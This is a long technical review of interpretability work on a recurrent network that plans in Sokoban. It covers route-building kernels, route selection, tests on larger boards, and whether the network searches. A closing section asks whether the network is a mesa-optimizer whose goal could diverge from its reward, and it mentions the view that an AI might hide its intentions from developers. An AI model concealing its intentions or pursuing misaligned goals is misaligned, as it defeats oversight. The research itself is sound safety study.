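Plan extension kernels connect these pieces. Taufeeque and colleagues describe two types: *linear* kernels, which lengthen a route by one square in the same direction, and *turn* kernels, which pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. The linear kernels work forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The turn kernels have smaller weights, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it. According to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides on the work by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues,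 turns appear near walls or near squares already marked with a perpendicular direction.

The following illustration shows one extension step with invented weights and no gates. In a row of six squares, a box is on square 1 and a target is on square 6. The encoder has already marked squares 1 and 5 in a box-right channel. Write $a_x$ for the channel's activation on square x. Each square keeps its value, adds 0.8 times the value on its left, adds 0.8 times the value on its right, and receives a stop signal $s_x$:

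$$a'_x = a_x + 0.8\,a_{x-1} + 0.8\,a_{x+1} + s_x$$

The stop signal is −0.8 on the target and 0 on the other squares. Ignoring everything outside the row, one step gives:

| Square | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The route has grown forwards onto square 2 and backwards onto square 4. In the next step, square 3 would receive 0.64 from each side and complete the route from the box to the target. The real network squashes its activations, so they can't keep growing as they would under this formula.

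The clear patterns in the paper come from averaging several kernels, and the individual kernels are less clear. Of the kernels that connect box-down channels to one another, the researchers say that many show the ideal pattern but most don't. The averages may still describe what the kernels do together, but they can't show what each one contributes.

Having several channels for the same direction also makes routes extend faster. With path channels in all three layers, a route can grow by up to three squares per tick. On one 20×20 level, routes had extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target after four steps according to the text, or by the fourth tick according to the figure caption. If the caption is right, the routes grew by about two squares per tick, and the encoder covered some of that distance immediately.

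### Stopping at walls and targets

Extension kernels apply the same weights everywhere, so without a stop signal they would continue a route through walls and past targets. In the illustration, square 5 would have passed 0.8 to the target, but the stop signal cancelled it.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a box-right channel of the second layer. A finished route in the first layer spilled over at both ends, towards the box and target squares, but negative contributions from the encoder and the first layer's target channels counteracted this. Walls also produce negative contributions, so the network rarely marks illegal pushes.

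### Backing out of dead ends

If the negative contribution at a wall is larger than the spill, the square's value becomes negative. The extension kernels then carry this negative value along the route as they do positive ones. Suppose square 6 in the illustration is a wall with a stop signal of −2. After one step, its value is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. At the next step, it passes 0.8 × (−1.2) = −0.96 back to square 5, which would cancel most of an activation of 1.

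The paper's example is a 20×20 level in which a chain growing backwards from the target reaches a junction. The chain continues straight instead of turning because the linear kernels are stronger. It then meets a wall, turns, and runs into another. The second wall gives the end of the chain a strongly negative value. Because the chain was growing backwards, this end is where the route would begin, so the forward kernels carry the negative value back towards the junction. The straight branch weakens, and the other branch becomes active and leads to the correct route. The correction takes about four steps of the game.

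To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the negative values near the second wall with positive values of the same size. The network no longer backed out, and its plan went straight through the wall.

They then searched 512 levels for similar cases, in which a planned move lost more than half of its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% (±5.0) of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% (±3.3) for short-term channels. They say the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also help the network choose between directions and avoid deadlocks.

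This is good evidence that neighbouring values control whether a planned move stays in the plan. The evidence that the negative value caused the move to be lost originally is weaker, because the edit also added a positive value, which the extension kernels would pass on as support. Setting the neighbour to zero instead would test the effect of removing the negative value alone.

A smaller experiment suggested a similar process before the work on Sokoban began. In *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a researcher at FAR.AI describes work from February 2023 on a recurrent network that learned to mark the path between two points in 9×9 mazes. Over 40 passes on a 33×33 maze, negative values in its output appeared to spread from dead ends and positive values from the two endpoints. At a junction, the spread appeared to pause until only one branch remained undecided.

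The researcher inferred this from pictures of the output, without editing the network. The task was also easier than Sokoban. The network learned from correct solutions, and the mazes had only one path between any two points, so removing dead ends was enough to find it. In Sokoban, a box may have several usable routes, so the network also needs a way to choose one.

### Choosing between two routes

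Taufeeque and colleagues call the selection process winner-takes-all. On each square, every short-term box-movement channel supports itself and suppresses the channels for the other three directions. A small lead therefore grows until only one direction remains active. Long-term channels don't take part, so the network can use them to store a later move from a square while a different move from the same square is about to happen.

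The team traced this process in a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Ticks here are counted from the start of the level, whereas in the paper the count restarts from zero at each step.

- **Tick 2:** Parts of both routes are visible because of the encoder. The down and right channels are about equally active on the box's square.
- **Ticks 3 to 5:** Linear kernels lengthen both routes, and turn kernels take them around their corners.
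- **Tick 6:** Down wins on the box's square.
- **Ticks 7 and 8:** The network continues to extend its plan, while the stronger direction suppresses the remains of the other route.

Since the two routes are equally long, the tie has to break somewhere else. The researchers trace it to the weights with which each channel supports itself, which are slightly larger for down than for right. Another illustration with invented numbers shows why a slight difference is enough. Let down keep 1.1 times its value at each step and right keep 1.0 times its value, while each loses half of the other's value. If both start at 1, they change as follows:

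| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.01 |

Down also shrinks in this example, but in the network the encoder and the extension kernels keep adding to it.

The researchers then set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Without them, neither direction could suppress the other, and both routes remained active. This is strong evidence that those kernels determine which route is chosen in this level. It doesn't show how often the agent relies on them in ordinary levels, or whether the direction that wins is usually the better one.

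### In what sense the weights model the game

The extension kernels contain the change in position that each move produces. If a planned push moves a box one square to the right, the kernels mark the next push at the box's new position. This is narrower than a full transition model of Sokoban, which would take a board and a move and return the next board. The stop signals add some of the rules about where a box cannot go.

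The published abstract's phrase "part of a learned transition model" is a fair description, because the network has no single representation of a future board. It plans for each box separately, and its extension kernels don't compute the whole board's state after a push. A box route can therefore look complete in the path channels even if the agent can't reach the square it would have to push from. When the network avoids such problems, other parts of it must have detected them.

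The mechanism also resembles the rule-based alternative to planning, in which marks spread across the board until they affect the agent's next move. In this network, though, each mark stands for a particular future push or step, and the marks spread according to where that move would leave the box or agent. The network therefore predicts some consequences of its moves, which meets part of Bush and colleagues' definition of planning.

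### What remains unexplained

The account better explains how the network builds a route for one box than how it coordinates four. The agent sometimes carries out part of one box's plan, switches to another box, and then returns to the first, which reduces the distance it walks. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how or when the network decides to switch. The mechanisms they describe also don't directly explain how the network gives two boxes different targets when both routes first lead to the same one.

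Small changes to a level, such as moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses, even when they don't affect which plan is best. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every open direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. The researchers don't know what produces this tendency.

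The 21 unlabelled channels may help explain how the agent builds and chooses a plan, and they seem to matter more on difficult levels. The team calls them heuristics and is confident that they affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels. Several of those path channels predict the next move with an AUC above 99%, which shows that the result of the calculation reaches them, but not how the unlabelled channels contributed to it. Some partly described channels are also puzzling. One marks future positions, but its values along the outer wall also rise steadily as the level goes on, as if tracking elapsed time.

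The researchers tried several methods that might have tested or completed their account: writing out the algorithm as an explicit causal graph, removing unnecessary parts of the network, finding its circuits automatically, and breaking its activations into simpler features with sparse autoencoders. None of these worked well. The explanation therefore rests on channels labelled by hand and on tests of separate mechanisms in a single trained network. Nobody has yet assembled those mechanisms into a program that plays Sokoban as the DRC does.

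## Tests on unfamiliar levels, other networks and other games

Most of the evidence so far comes from two DRC(3,3) networks, tested on boards of the size they trained on. If they learned a general way to build routes, it should also work on levels unlike any in training, and other networks trained on Sokoban might develop something similar. Both teams checked this, but usually with fewer examples and fewer kinds of test than they used on their main networks.

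### Levels unlike any in training

Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board and ran the network on levels where it could not move anything. In the five examples they show, the decoded arrows still connected boxes to targets. They take this as evidence that the network searches for routes between boxes and targets.

The weights of the other team's network suggest a simpler explanation. Its encoder starts pieces of a route near every box and target, and its extension kernels join them. Neither step needs an agent on the board. The result therefore supports the idea that the network plans box routes before the agent's walk, but it is weak evidence of search. The researchers also had to judge these plans by eye, because without an agent there were no moves to compare them with.

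In some of these levels, the network formed a plan and then lost it completely many steps later. Bush and colleagues could not explain this. Long waits may be part of the reason. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level that their agent solved with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. In both cases, the board stayed unchanged for much longer than it usually does in play.

Adding boxes caused less trouble. Bush and colleagues show five levels with five or six boxes and as many targets, and the decoded plans again connected boxes to targets. DeepMind's researchers had already found that a DRC trained on four boxes could solve levels with up to seven. The decoded plans suggest that this is because the network applies the same weights around every box, so it plans a route for a fifth box in the same way as for the first four.

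The levels with changing walls are more informative about how plans are revised. The network had responded to all five new walls but to only three of five openings, which looked like a sign that it repairs broken routes without comparing working ones. However, the openings did not all appear at the same time:

| When the wall disappeared | Levels | Plans that switched to the shorter route |
|---|---|---|
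| After the first step | 2 | 2 |
| After the second step | 2 | 1 |
| After the third step | 1 | 0 |

All five blocking walls appeared after the first step. The network responded to all seven changes made at that point, whether they closed a route or opened one. The apparent difference between new walls and new openings may therefore be due to when the changes were made. A plan might become harder to replace as it settles, which would fit the researchers' suggestion that the network treats some routes as complete. But they show only the first six steps of each level, so late changes also had less time to affect the decoded plan.

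### Replacing the output layer

The DRC's recurrent layers can run on a board of any size because they apply the same kernels at every square, but its output layer takes exactly 3,200 inputs, the number a 10×10 board produces. To test larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layer with a much smaller one made from probes.

They trained one linear probe for each of the four moves and applied it to every square of the third layer's output, after the last tick. Each probe p then gave a map of scores for its move. To turn the map into one number, they combined its average, its maximum and the share of squares with a positive score:

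$$s_a = 1.21\,\text{mean}(p_a) - 0.06\,\max(p_a) + 0.21\,\text{share}(p_a) + b_a$$

Here $a$ is a move and $b_a$ is a constant for that move. The agent takes the move with the highest total. This works because the trained network already copies its next move to every square of its pooled next-action channels. An average also doesn't grow with the number of squares, so the same formula applies to larger boards. The replacement has 135 parameters, compared with about 0.8 million in the original layer.

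The team fitted the formula to the original layer's choices on 3,000 Boxoban levels. It matched those choices 83% of the time in training and 77.9% of the time on medium validation levels. The second figure is agreement per move, not the share of levels solved. If disagreements occurred independently, the chance of matching the original agent throughout a 30-step game would be

$$0.779^{30} \approx 0.0006,$$

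or about one in 1,800. The modified agent still solves many levels, so most disagreements must do little harm. Some are probably between equally short walks, and the agent can recover from others as long as it hasn't pushed a box somewhere it can't leave.

### Larger boards and harder puzzles

The team tested the modified network on levels that Borgar Þorsteinsson had collected online, without any further training of the recurrent layers:

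| Size of level | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides over 10 | 484 | 64 (13%) |
| One side over 10 | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| Neither side over 10 | 486 | 221 (45%) |

The largest boards the network solved measured 18×21 and 14×27. Both have 378 squares, nearly four times as many as the 10×10 training boards. A network that had only memorised responses to the training boards would be very unlikely to solve boards this large.

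Size only partly explains the low scores, however. The agent failed more than half of the levels that fit within the original dimensions. It solved 87% of a collection made for children, but none of the 40 levels in Nabokosmos, all of which fit on a training-sized board. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the agent scores lower on collections that people find harder.

Difficulty matters just as much among the large levels. The breakdown by collection implies that, without thinking steps, the network solved 59 levels with both sides over 10. (The total of 64 may include some that it solved only with thinking steps.) Fifty-six of these 59 came from *Sokoban Jr. 1*, *Sokoban Jr. 2* and *Simple sokoban*. The network solved about half of the 110 large levels in these three collections, but only three of the 370 in all the others. It can therefore apply what it learned to much larger boards if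 the puzzle is easy, but there is little evidence that it can solve large, hard puzzles.

Extra thinking time rarely changed this. The researchers tried between 2 and 128 thinking steps, doubling the number each time. Two to four steps helped somewhat on most collections, and more usually added nothing. One exception was a level that the agent solved only after 128 steps.

### Why long routes fail

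Puzzles designed by people make it hard to separate the length of a route from the difficulty of finding it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore built zig-zag levels, in which the agent must push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route is simple but gets longer as the board grows. The network solved these levels up to 15×15, which has five lanes, but failed from 16×16 onwards, however many thinking steps it had. It pushed boxes through some of the lanes on these larger boards but couldn't complete the route.

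Taufeeque and colleagues later found the likely reason by examining the path channels. On a 40×40 level, the planned route faded as it grew and couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on small boards, so training had never required its weights to extend a route further.

This also explains why extra ticks don't help. If each square passes on a weaker signal than it received, the route dies out at a certain distance however long the network runs. More ticks would extend the route if it had only run out of time.

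To make the signal last longer, the team scaled up the recurrent kernels, which update the hidden state, by a factor of 1.2 without retraining the network. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a level with a dead end at 40×40; before the change, it had solved that level at 20×20 but not at 30×30. On still larger boards, the route faded again.

The team's main text gives the multiplier for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but their appendix gives 1.2. The value that worked is probably 1.2, because the appendix also shows that with a multiplier of 1.4 on the same level, the plan is stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere change chaotically.

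A simple calculation shows why the choice of multiplier matters so much. Suppose each square passes 0.8 of its activation to the next, an invented figure, and ignore everything else in the network. An initial activation of 1 then changes with distance as follows:

| Multiplier | Passed on per square | After 15 squares | After 40 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
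| 1.4 | 1.12 | 5.5 | 93 |

With a multiplier of 1.2, the signal still fades but reaches much further, and with 1.4 it grows at every step. Activations in the real network can't reach 93, but strong signals could persist on wrong routes and outweigh the negative values that normally remove them.

The experiment is good evidence that fading activations limit plan length. It is weaker evidence that the plan extension kernels alone are responsible, because the team scaled all the kernels that carry information from the layer below and from the layer's own previous output. Scaling every weight in the network worked less well, as did scaling only the kernels of the path channels, so other channels may also need a stronger signal to support a long route.

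The DRC learned a procedure that can run on any board but works only over a limited distance. A conventional search program can run out of time or memory, but it stores a position forty moves away as reliably as one four moves away.

### More networks with the same design

The account of path channels and extension kernels came from one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues later looked for the same structures in four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from a different random start. Labelling every channel by hand would have taken too long, so they wrote a program that labelled a channel if it predicted a particular kind of move with an AUC above 0.95.

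The program found 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels in each new network. All four networks had both short-term and long-term channels, although one had only two long-term channels. Averaged kernels again extended routes forwards and backwards.

The counts are approximate. In the original network, the program found 31 box-movement channels and 7 agent-movement channels, where people had labelled 20 and 10. Its labels agreed with the human ones at an F1 of 73.7%.

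It is also unclear how many of the new networks have kernels that make competing directions suppress each other. The researchers report this pattern in all four new networks in one place, but in "most" networks in another. They compared channels and weights but report no edits to the new networks, so the causal evidence for backing out of dead ends and choosing between routes still comes from the original network. Even so, the similarities between the networks make it unlikely that the basic way of storing and extending a route was an accident of one training run.

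### Different numbers of layers and ticks

Bush and colleagues also trained two DRCs that each perform nine layers of computation per move. DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, while DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once. They trained both for 100 million steps, less than half as long as their main agent.

| | DRC(1,9) | DRC(9,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen levels solved | 84.9% | 94.2% |
| Ticks during five thinking steps | 45 | 5 |
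| Extra medium levels solved with those steps | 0.8% | 5.3% |

Probes predicted future moves from both networks' activations much better than from the raw board, and the predictions improved during thinking steps. Edits to the plan changed both agents' behaviour. A network can therefore form a plan without several ticks per move, and without several layers.

The small benefit for DRC(1,9) is harder to explain. Its decoded plan came to match its later moves more closely over 45 ticks, yet the agent solved hardly any more levels. The plan may have become more settled without improving, and a single layer may not be able to correct the mistakes that keep the agent from solving a level.

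In DRC(9,1), the plan appeared mainly in the later layers. Probes found box directions reliably at layers 6 to 8 and agent directions at layers 8 and 9. Edits to box directions worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. The team suggests that the network computes its box routes at layer 6 and only stores them afterwards. Edits to agent directions worked better in later layers, which may compute how the agent should carry out those routes. The order is the same in the main DRC(3,3) networks, but the researchers had to multiply the probe vectors by four to get these results.

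Taufeeque and colleagues say their main findings also hold for the smallest version, DRC(1,1), whose decoded plan improves with thinking time. However, they report only probe and behavioural results for it, so they haven't shown that this plan guides its moves.

### A network without memory

A ResNet is a stronger test of whether planning depends on the DRC's design, because it carries no information from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers, each with 32 channels, and Taufeeque and colleagues trained one with nine blocks, most with 64 channels.

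Both teams could predict future box moves from the activations at individual squares. Probes on single layers did best in the first half of each network, at about layer 10 of 24 in one and within the first four of nine in the other. The plan seems to develop from layer to layer, much as a DRC's plan develops from tick to tick. Later layers may then use the plan to choose a move and no longer need to keep all of it.

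When Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes on single layers of a ResNet, F1 reached at most 63.9%, compared with 84.5% for all the layers together. They think different layers compute different parts of the plan. The plan didn't improve as the agent played, because a ResNet has to work it out again from each new board. For the same reason, a ResNet can't benefit from thinking steps or from pacing to gain time.

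Bush and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that a ResNet can learn to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude only that the network represents a plan, and they report no edits that would show it acts on that plan. Memory may matter mainly for correcting a plan, which would help explain why the DRC does much better than the ResNet on medium levels.

### Beyond Sokoban

There is much less evidence from other games. Bush and colleagues report preliminary probing results for a DRC playing Mini PacMan, a small maze game based on Pac-Man, which they consider evidence of planning. They still leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

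Mini PacMan is a useful comparison because Sokoban suits bidirectional search. Every box in Sokoban needs a target, so a network can build a route from both ends. Mini PacMan, in which the player collects food and avoids ghosts, has no such fixed pairs. Bush and colleagues similarly argue that agents may benefit from learning a planning method suited to their environment, and that bidirectional search is not necessarily a good choice elsewhere.

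In 2024, Erik Jenner and others found signs of look-ahead in the chess network Leela Chess Zero. However, Bush and colleagues point out that that study did not investigate a wider ability to plan. Leela also learned from games played with an explicit search program, so it can't show what model-free training produces by itself.

Mini PacMan is still played on a grid, and all the networks these two teams examined have internal activations arranged in a grid. The square-by-square probes, the extension kernels and the use of the same weights on larger boards all depend on this match between the network and the board.

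Taufeeque and colleagues say a transformer or an ordinary LSTM might learn a different algorithm. Bush and colleagues expect their general method to work on other agents, though probes that read one square may not. For a simulated robot controlled by a network without a spatial layout, researchers would have to probe a whole layer at once and guess which future events the agent might represent.

The ordinary LSTM that DeepMind trained on Sokoban would be a good network to test first. It learned the game without an internal grid and gained nothing from extra thinking time. If probes found future moves in its state, and editing those representations changed its behavior, that would show that a network can plan without an internal grid. If the probes found none, the grid might be essential to the kind of planning seen in the DRC, or the LSTM might store its plan in a form that linear probes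 can't read.

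## Whether the network evaluates plans, and what it represents about targets

Both teams agree that the DRC forms plans and acts on them, but they disagree about whether it searches by evaluating several plans and selecting the best. If it does, it needs a way to score plans, and the obvious measure in Sokoban is how many boxes end up on targets. A network that only connects boxes to targets would still have to represent where the targets are, but it may never represent them as worth reaching.

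### Two readings of revised plans

Bush and colleagues argue that the network evaluates plans, citing how it drops unworkable ones during the first few steps. They liken the process to a parallel form of bidirectional search.

They also suggest that searching from both ends may explain why DeepMind's researchers found that the DRC could rival networks designed to search forwards. With three options at each step, a program that only searches forwards may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences to find a ten-step route, while one that searches from both ends needs to examine about 2 × 3⁵ = 486. The DRC probably saves much less, because it marks squares instead of listing sequences. Two pieces of a route that grow towards each other meet in about half the time one piece would take alone.

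Taufeeque and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search explicitly. They had seen the network replace one plan with another, but had not found two plans present at once or any mechanism that compared their values. They also cited the weak link between how many thinking steps the network needed on a level and how much work A* did on it. They acknowledged that the DRC may search with a different heuristic, and said the rest of their evidence fits either search or the gradual improvement of a single plan.

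Their later work removes one of these grounds. In the level with two equally good routes, both stayed active in the path channels for several ticks before one suppressed the other. Taufeeque and colleagues also noted one channel that seems to mark every path leading to a target, and another that seems to hold alternative routes. Removing the second channel made some solutions slightly longer. These notes are informal, but together with the traced level they show that the network sometimes generates more than one partial plan, so the dispute is now mostly about whether it evaluates them.

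### Looking for the value of a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the critic's estimate of future reward from the recurrent layers and measured how much of its variation each probe explained. The ranges cover the different layers:

| Input to the probe | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Activations from the whole board | 97.7% to 99.7% |
| Activations averaged over the board | 95.2% to 99.5% |
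| Activations at one square | 41.0% to 79.2% |

Averaging discards almost all information about where things are, yet the probe still predicts the critic's estimate nearly perfectly. The researchers think it indirectly counts the squares that the agent will step on. The reward makes this plausible. If one box remains and the agent will finish in n steps, the discounted return is

$$V(n) = 11 \times 0.97^{\,n-1} - 0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.97^{\,n}}{0.03}.$$

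This gives about 9.3 for five steps and 4.6 for twenty. A network that has already marked the agent's path can estimate the return by adding up the marks.

If the network also scored competing plans, the single-square probes might give different values along different routes. The researchers looked for such a pattern by eye and found none. But the test could easily have missed one, because every square had the same label, the critic's estimate for the whole position, so the probes weren't trained to distinguish routes. A better test would force the agent down each of two routes, record both returns, and check whether the network's state before the choice predicts the difference between them.

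The network computes the critic's output after the last recurrent layer and does not feed it back, so that output cannot select between routes. The recurrent layers could still use some of the same information, but they would need their own way of using it to choose a route.

### Path activations as action values

The path channels are the main candidate for such a mechanism. An action value is the reward an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and the best actions afterwards:

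$$Q(s,a) = r + 0.97 \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here r is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. An agent with accurate action values needs no further look-ahead, because it can take the action with the highest value.

The path channels have a similar layout, with activations for each square and direction. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these activations work somewhat like action values. They kept the comparison when they changed the paper's title from *Interpreting learned search* to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. In slides for their 2026 talk, they call what they found "sort of a value function".

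Three features of the network support the comparison. Negative activation spreads back from walls much as a poor outcome in the equation lowers the value of earlier actions. The competition between directions on a square resembles choosing the action with the highest value. Other channels can also influence the choice by adding activation to a route or subtracting it, which gives the network a simple way to apply learned rules about which routes to avoid.

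The comparison fails in other ways. An action value depends on the whole board, while the DRC plans for each box separately. Each layer has its own version of the plan, and a route's strength settles gradually as its squares influence one another.

A bigger difference is the direction in which the signals travel. In the equation, information passes only from later states to earlier actions, because the reward a box can earn from a square does not depend on how the box got there. In the DRC, activation also spreads forwards from the box, so a strong activation may mean that a push connects well to the box, to the target, or to both.

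Some channels appear to hold values. One long-term channel marks pushes to the right that end on a target, and it is more active closer to the target. Discounted values would also rise closer to the target, since the expected return is 10.9 points with one push remaining and about 8.5 with seven. But a route that grows backwards from the target and fades with distance would produce the same pattern.

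The step penalty is a better way to distinguish the two explanations. If the path activations were accurate action values, they would be lower for longer routes, but according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels do not capture plan length at all.

### How a longer route can win

The DRC usually chooses the shorter of two routes. Routes grow about one square at a time, so the shorter one normally connects the box to the target first, becomes stronger and suppresses the other. If a seven-square route and a thirteen-square route both grew by one square from each end at every pass, the first would be complete after four passes and the second after seven.

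Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level where a box could reach its target by a left-hand path of length 13 or a right-hand path of length 7. To remove the shorter path's head start, they wrote both paths into the network's starting state, leaving two squares of each for the network to fill in. Both paths reached the target, but the longer one did so with more activation, and the network deleted the shorter one. When they left three squares of the longer path and two of the shorter one unfilled, the network kept the shorter path.

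If this box is the last one and the agent needs no steps except the pushes, the formula above gives a return of 8.5 for seven pushes and 6.5 for thirteen. A network that compared the two plans by expected reward should have chosen the shorter one in both cases.

The result comes from a single level and a starting state that would not arise in normal play. In the first case, both paths had the same number of squares to fill in, so something other than length must also have decided the outcome. The researchers attribute the win to the kernels that extend a route in a straight line, but a preference for one direction could have helped, as it did in the level with two equally good routes. A mirror image of the new level would test for a similar bias. Even if that bias exists, a plan nearly twice as long still won, so length cannot have had much influence.

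A race of this kind can still be a form of search in the usual sense. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, also finds the shortest path without comparing lengths. It explores all positions one step away, then all those two steps away, and stops when it reaches the goal. The stricter definition in this debate requires a choice between plans based on their value, and here the algorithms differ:

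| Algorithm | What it explores next | How it chooses a plan |
|---|---|---|
| A* | the position with the lowest distance so far plus estimated distance left | actual length of the path |
| MuZero | moves favoured by a learned policy and by the values found so far | estimated values passed back up the tree |
| DRC | neighbouring squares, with straight lines favoured over turns | strongest direction on each square |

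The DRC clearly selects between routes. It also evaluates them in a limited sense, because routes that hit walls lose activation and routes that connect gain it. There is little evidence that it predicts the full outcome of each plan and compares the results.

A rare failure also suggests that the network does not compare complete plans by their total reward. In one medium training level, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target. It placed one box, removed it, put the other box there, and repeated this. Each swap earns nothing overall and loses reward through the extra steps, so a network that compared complete plans would have a clear reason to stop. A search that looked only a few moves ahead could make the same mistake. The researchers compare the failure to Sussman's anomaly, described by Gerald Sussman in 1973, in which a planner that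 handles subgoals one at a time keeps undoing its own work.

### Is the DRC a mesa-optimizer?

Evan Hubinger and others introduced the term mesa-optimizer in 2019 for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. Gradient descent optimizes a network's weights to earn more reward, and the trained network is a mesa-optimizer if it also optimizes for something when it runs. A mesa-optimizer's goal may differ from the one its designers rewarded, and making the two match is called inner alignment.

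When FAR AI announced its trained DRC on the Alignment Forum in 2024, it presented the network as the first clear-cut mesa-optimizer available for study. In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues say that their work settles whether mesa-optimizers exist, citing the network's planning process and what they regard as its learned value function. They note that this function ignores the step penalty in the training reward, a difference they consider benign.

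How well the DRC fits the term "mesa-optimizer" depends on the definition. In the paper, a mesa-optimizer is an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The DRC fits this fairly well, because it builds plans that usually solve the level, and the agent acts on them. But Taufeeque and colleagues, in their slides, define optimization as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. To meet that definition, the path activations would have to measure how good a plan is, which they do only partly.

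Before anyone had traced the weights, a commenter on FAR AI's post asked whether the network used extra time to search, or only to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The commenter pointed out that Hubinger and others count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through a space of possibilities.

The later evidence only partly answers this objection. The features the network extracts include future pushes, and changing them changes where the agent goes, so the extra computation helps build a plan. But a deeper network could build a plan in the same way, as the two teams' ResNets appear to do. Feature extraction and planning can therefore be the same process, and it is still unclear whether the network compares outcomes.

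Another commenter asked what would happen if a corridor were made longer without changing the strategy the level required. This would hardly affect a planner that could treat the whole corridor as a single decision, but later results on the zig-zag levels showed that it does affect the DRC.

The strongest reason to doubt that the network evaluates plans is that a fixed local procedure can produce a plan without comparing outcomes against any represented objective. Dead-end filling, for example, solves a maze by blocking every open square with walls on three sides and repeating until only the path between the two endpoints remains. That path is a correct plan, but no step of the procedure checks where a path leads or whether one path is better than another.

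In his AXRP interview, Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that the maze network's method could be called planning but works only for that kind of problem. The network has an activation for every position the agent could be in. He expected Sokoban to require something more general, because it has too many possible states to fit into the network's activations. On an open 8×8 board, four boxes can be arranged in 635,376 ways, and the agent can be on any of the 60 remaining squares, giving about 38 million states.

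The DRC avoids most of this complexity by planning for one box at a time. A box can be on any of 64 squares and move in four directions, so the network needs to represent only 256 possible pushes, which fit easily into its channels. Its method is therefore closer to the maze network's than Garriga-Alonso expected. It is more elaborate than filling dead ends, and it chooses between usable routes, but it is still mostly local.

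Garriga-Alonso had also hoped to recognise planning by checking whether a network assigns a number to each possible future and picks the future with the highest number. By the time of the interview he doubted this approach, partly because he thought an AI could hide its intentions from its developers without much explicit look-ahead. The DRC does pick the highest of several numbers when directions compete, but it does so separately on each square, and the numbers measure the support a push gets from neighbouring parts of the route as much as the outcome it leads to.

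It is also unclear whether the DRC has a single goal. Some commenters on FAR AI's post discussed shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of tendencies, or shards, that are active in different situations. One suggested that pacing at the start of a level could be a shard for gaining time to plan, but wondered whether allowing such shards would undermine the theory. Another suggested a "confusion" shard and doubted that the agent would behave like a utility maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest expected value.

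The network does not seem to represent clearly that it is pacing. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect pacing, and it had an F1 of 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. This result slightly favors the explanation that the network wanders when its plan is poor over the explanation that it deliberately waits, although it could pace for a purpose without representing that it is pacing.

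In the AXRP interview, Garriga-Alonso said that trained networks probably have extra tendencies, such as going right, and that researchers might find some in this one. He still thought training had strongly favoured the goal of solving the level. The preference for down over right is a small example, but it affects the choice of route only when two routes are otherwise almost equal.

The evidence therefore supports calling the DRC a learned planner whose plans are directed at solving levels. It does not yet show that the network is a mesa-optimizer in the stricter sense of searching through options and ranking them by an objective it represents. A forum reply, apparently from one of the researchers, was more cautious than the announcement, calling the DRC "a really good mesa-optimizer candidate" and adding that it remained to be seen how good.

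### What the channels hold about targets

An objective of this kind would have to involve targets, and several channels respond to them strongly. Taufeeque and colleagues classify eight channels as entity channels, which mostly mark target locations. Their notes show that this label is approximate. One channel is positive on targets and negative on boxes and the agent, another marks squares above and below targets, and a third responds mainly when the agent is below a box that is on a target.

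In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well individual third-layer channels identify targets. One channel marks all four targets with an F1 of 97.8%. The later inventory lists this channel among the combined path channels rather than in the entity group, probably because it also responds weakly to the boxes' future positions. A second channel is positive on boxes and targets that the agent still has to match up (F1 92.8%) and negative on targets that already have a box (93.0%).

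At least one entity channel has a strong effect on the agent. The channel is positive on targets and negative on boxes, and when Taufeeque and colleagues removed it, this affected the agent on 18 of 20 levels. Because the channel marks both boxes and targets, the test does not show how much of the effect came from losing the information about targets.

### Which target comes next

The network might also represent which target the agent will fill next. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to pick out that square, and another to pick out the box that the agent will move next. They then edited the network with both probes and measured how often the agent's action changed to match:

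| Probe | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The F1 for the next target is hard to interpret without a baseline. Imagine a probe that marks every empty target, and suppose that the agent spends equal time with four, three, two and one of them left. Out of every ten squares it marked, four would be correct, so its precision would be 0.4. It would never miss the right square, so its recall would be 1:

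$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 1}{0.4 + 1} \approx 0.57$$

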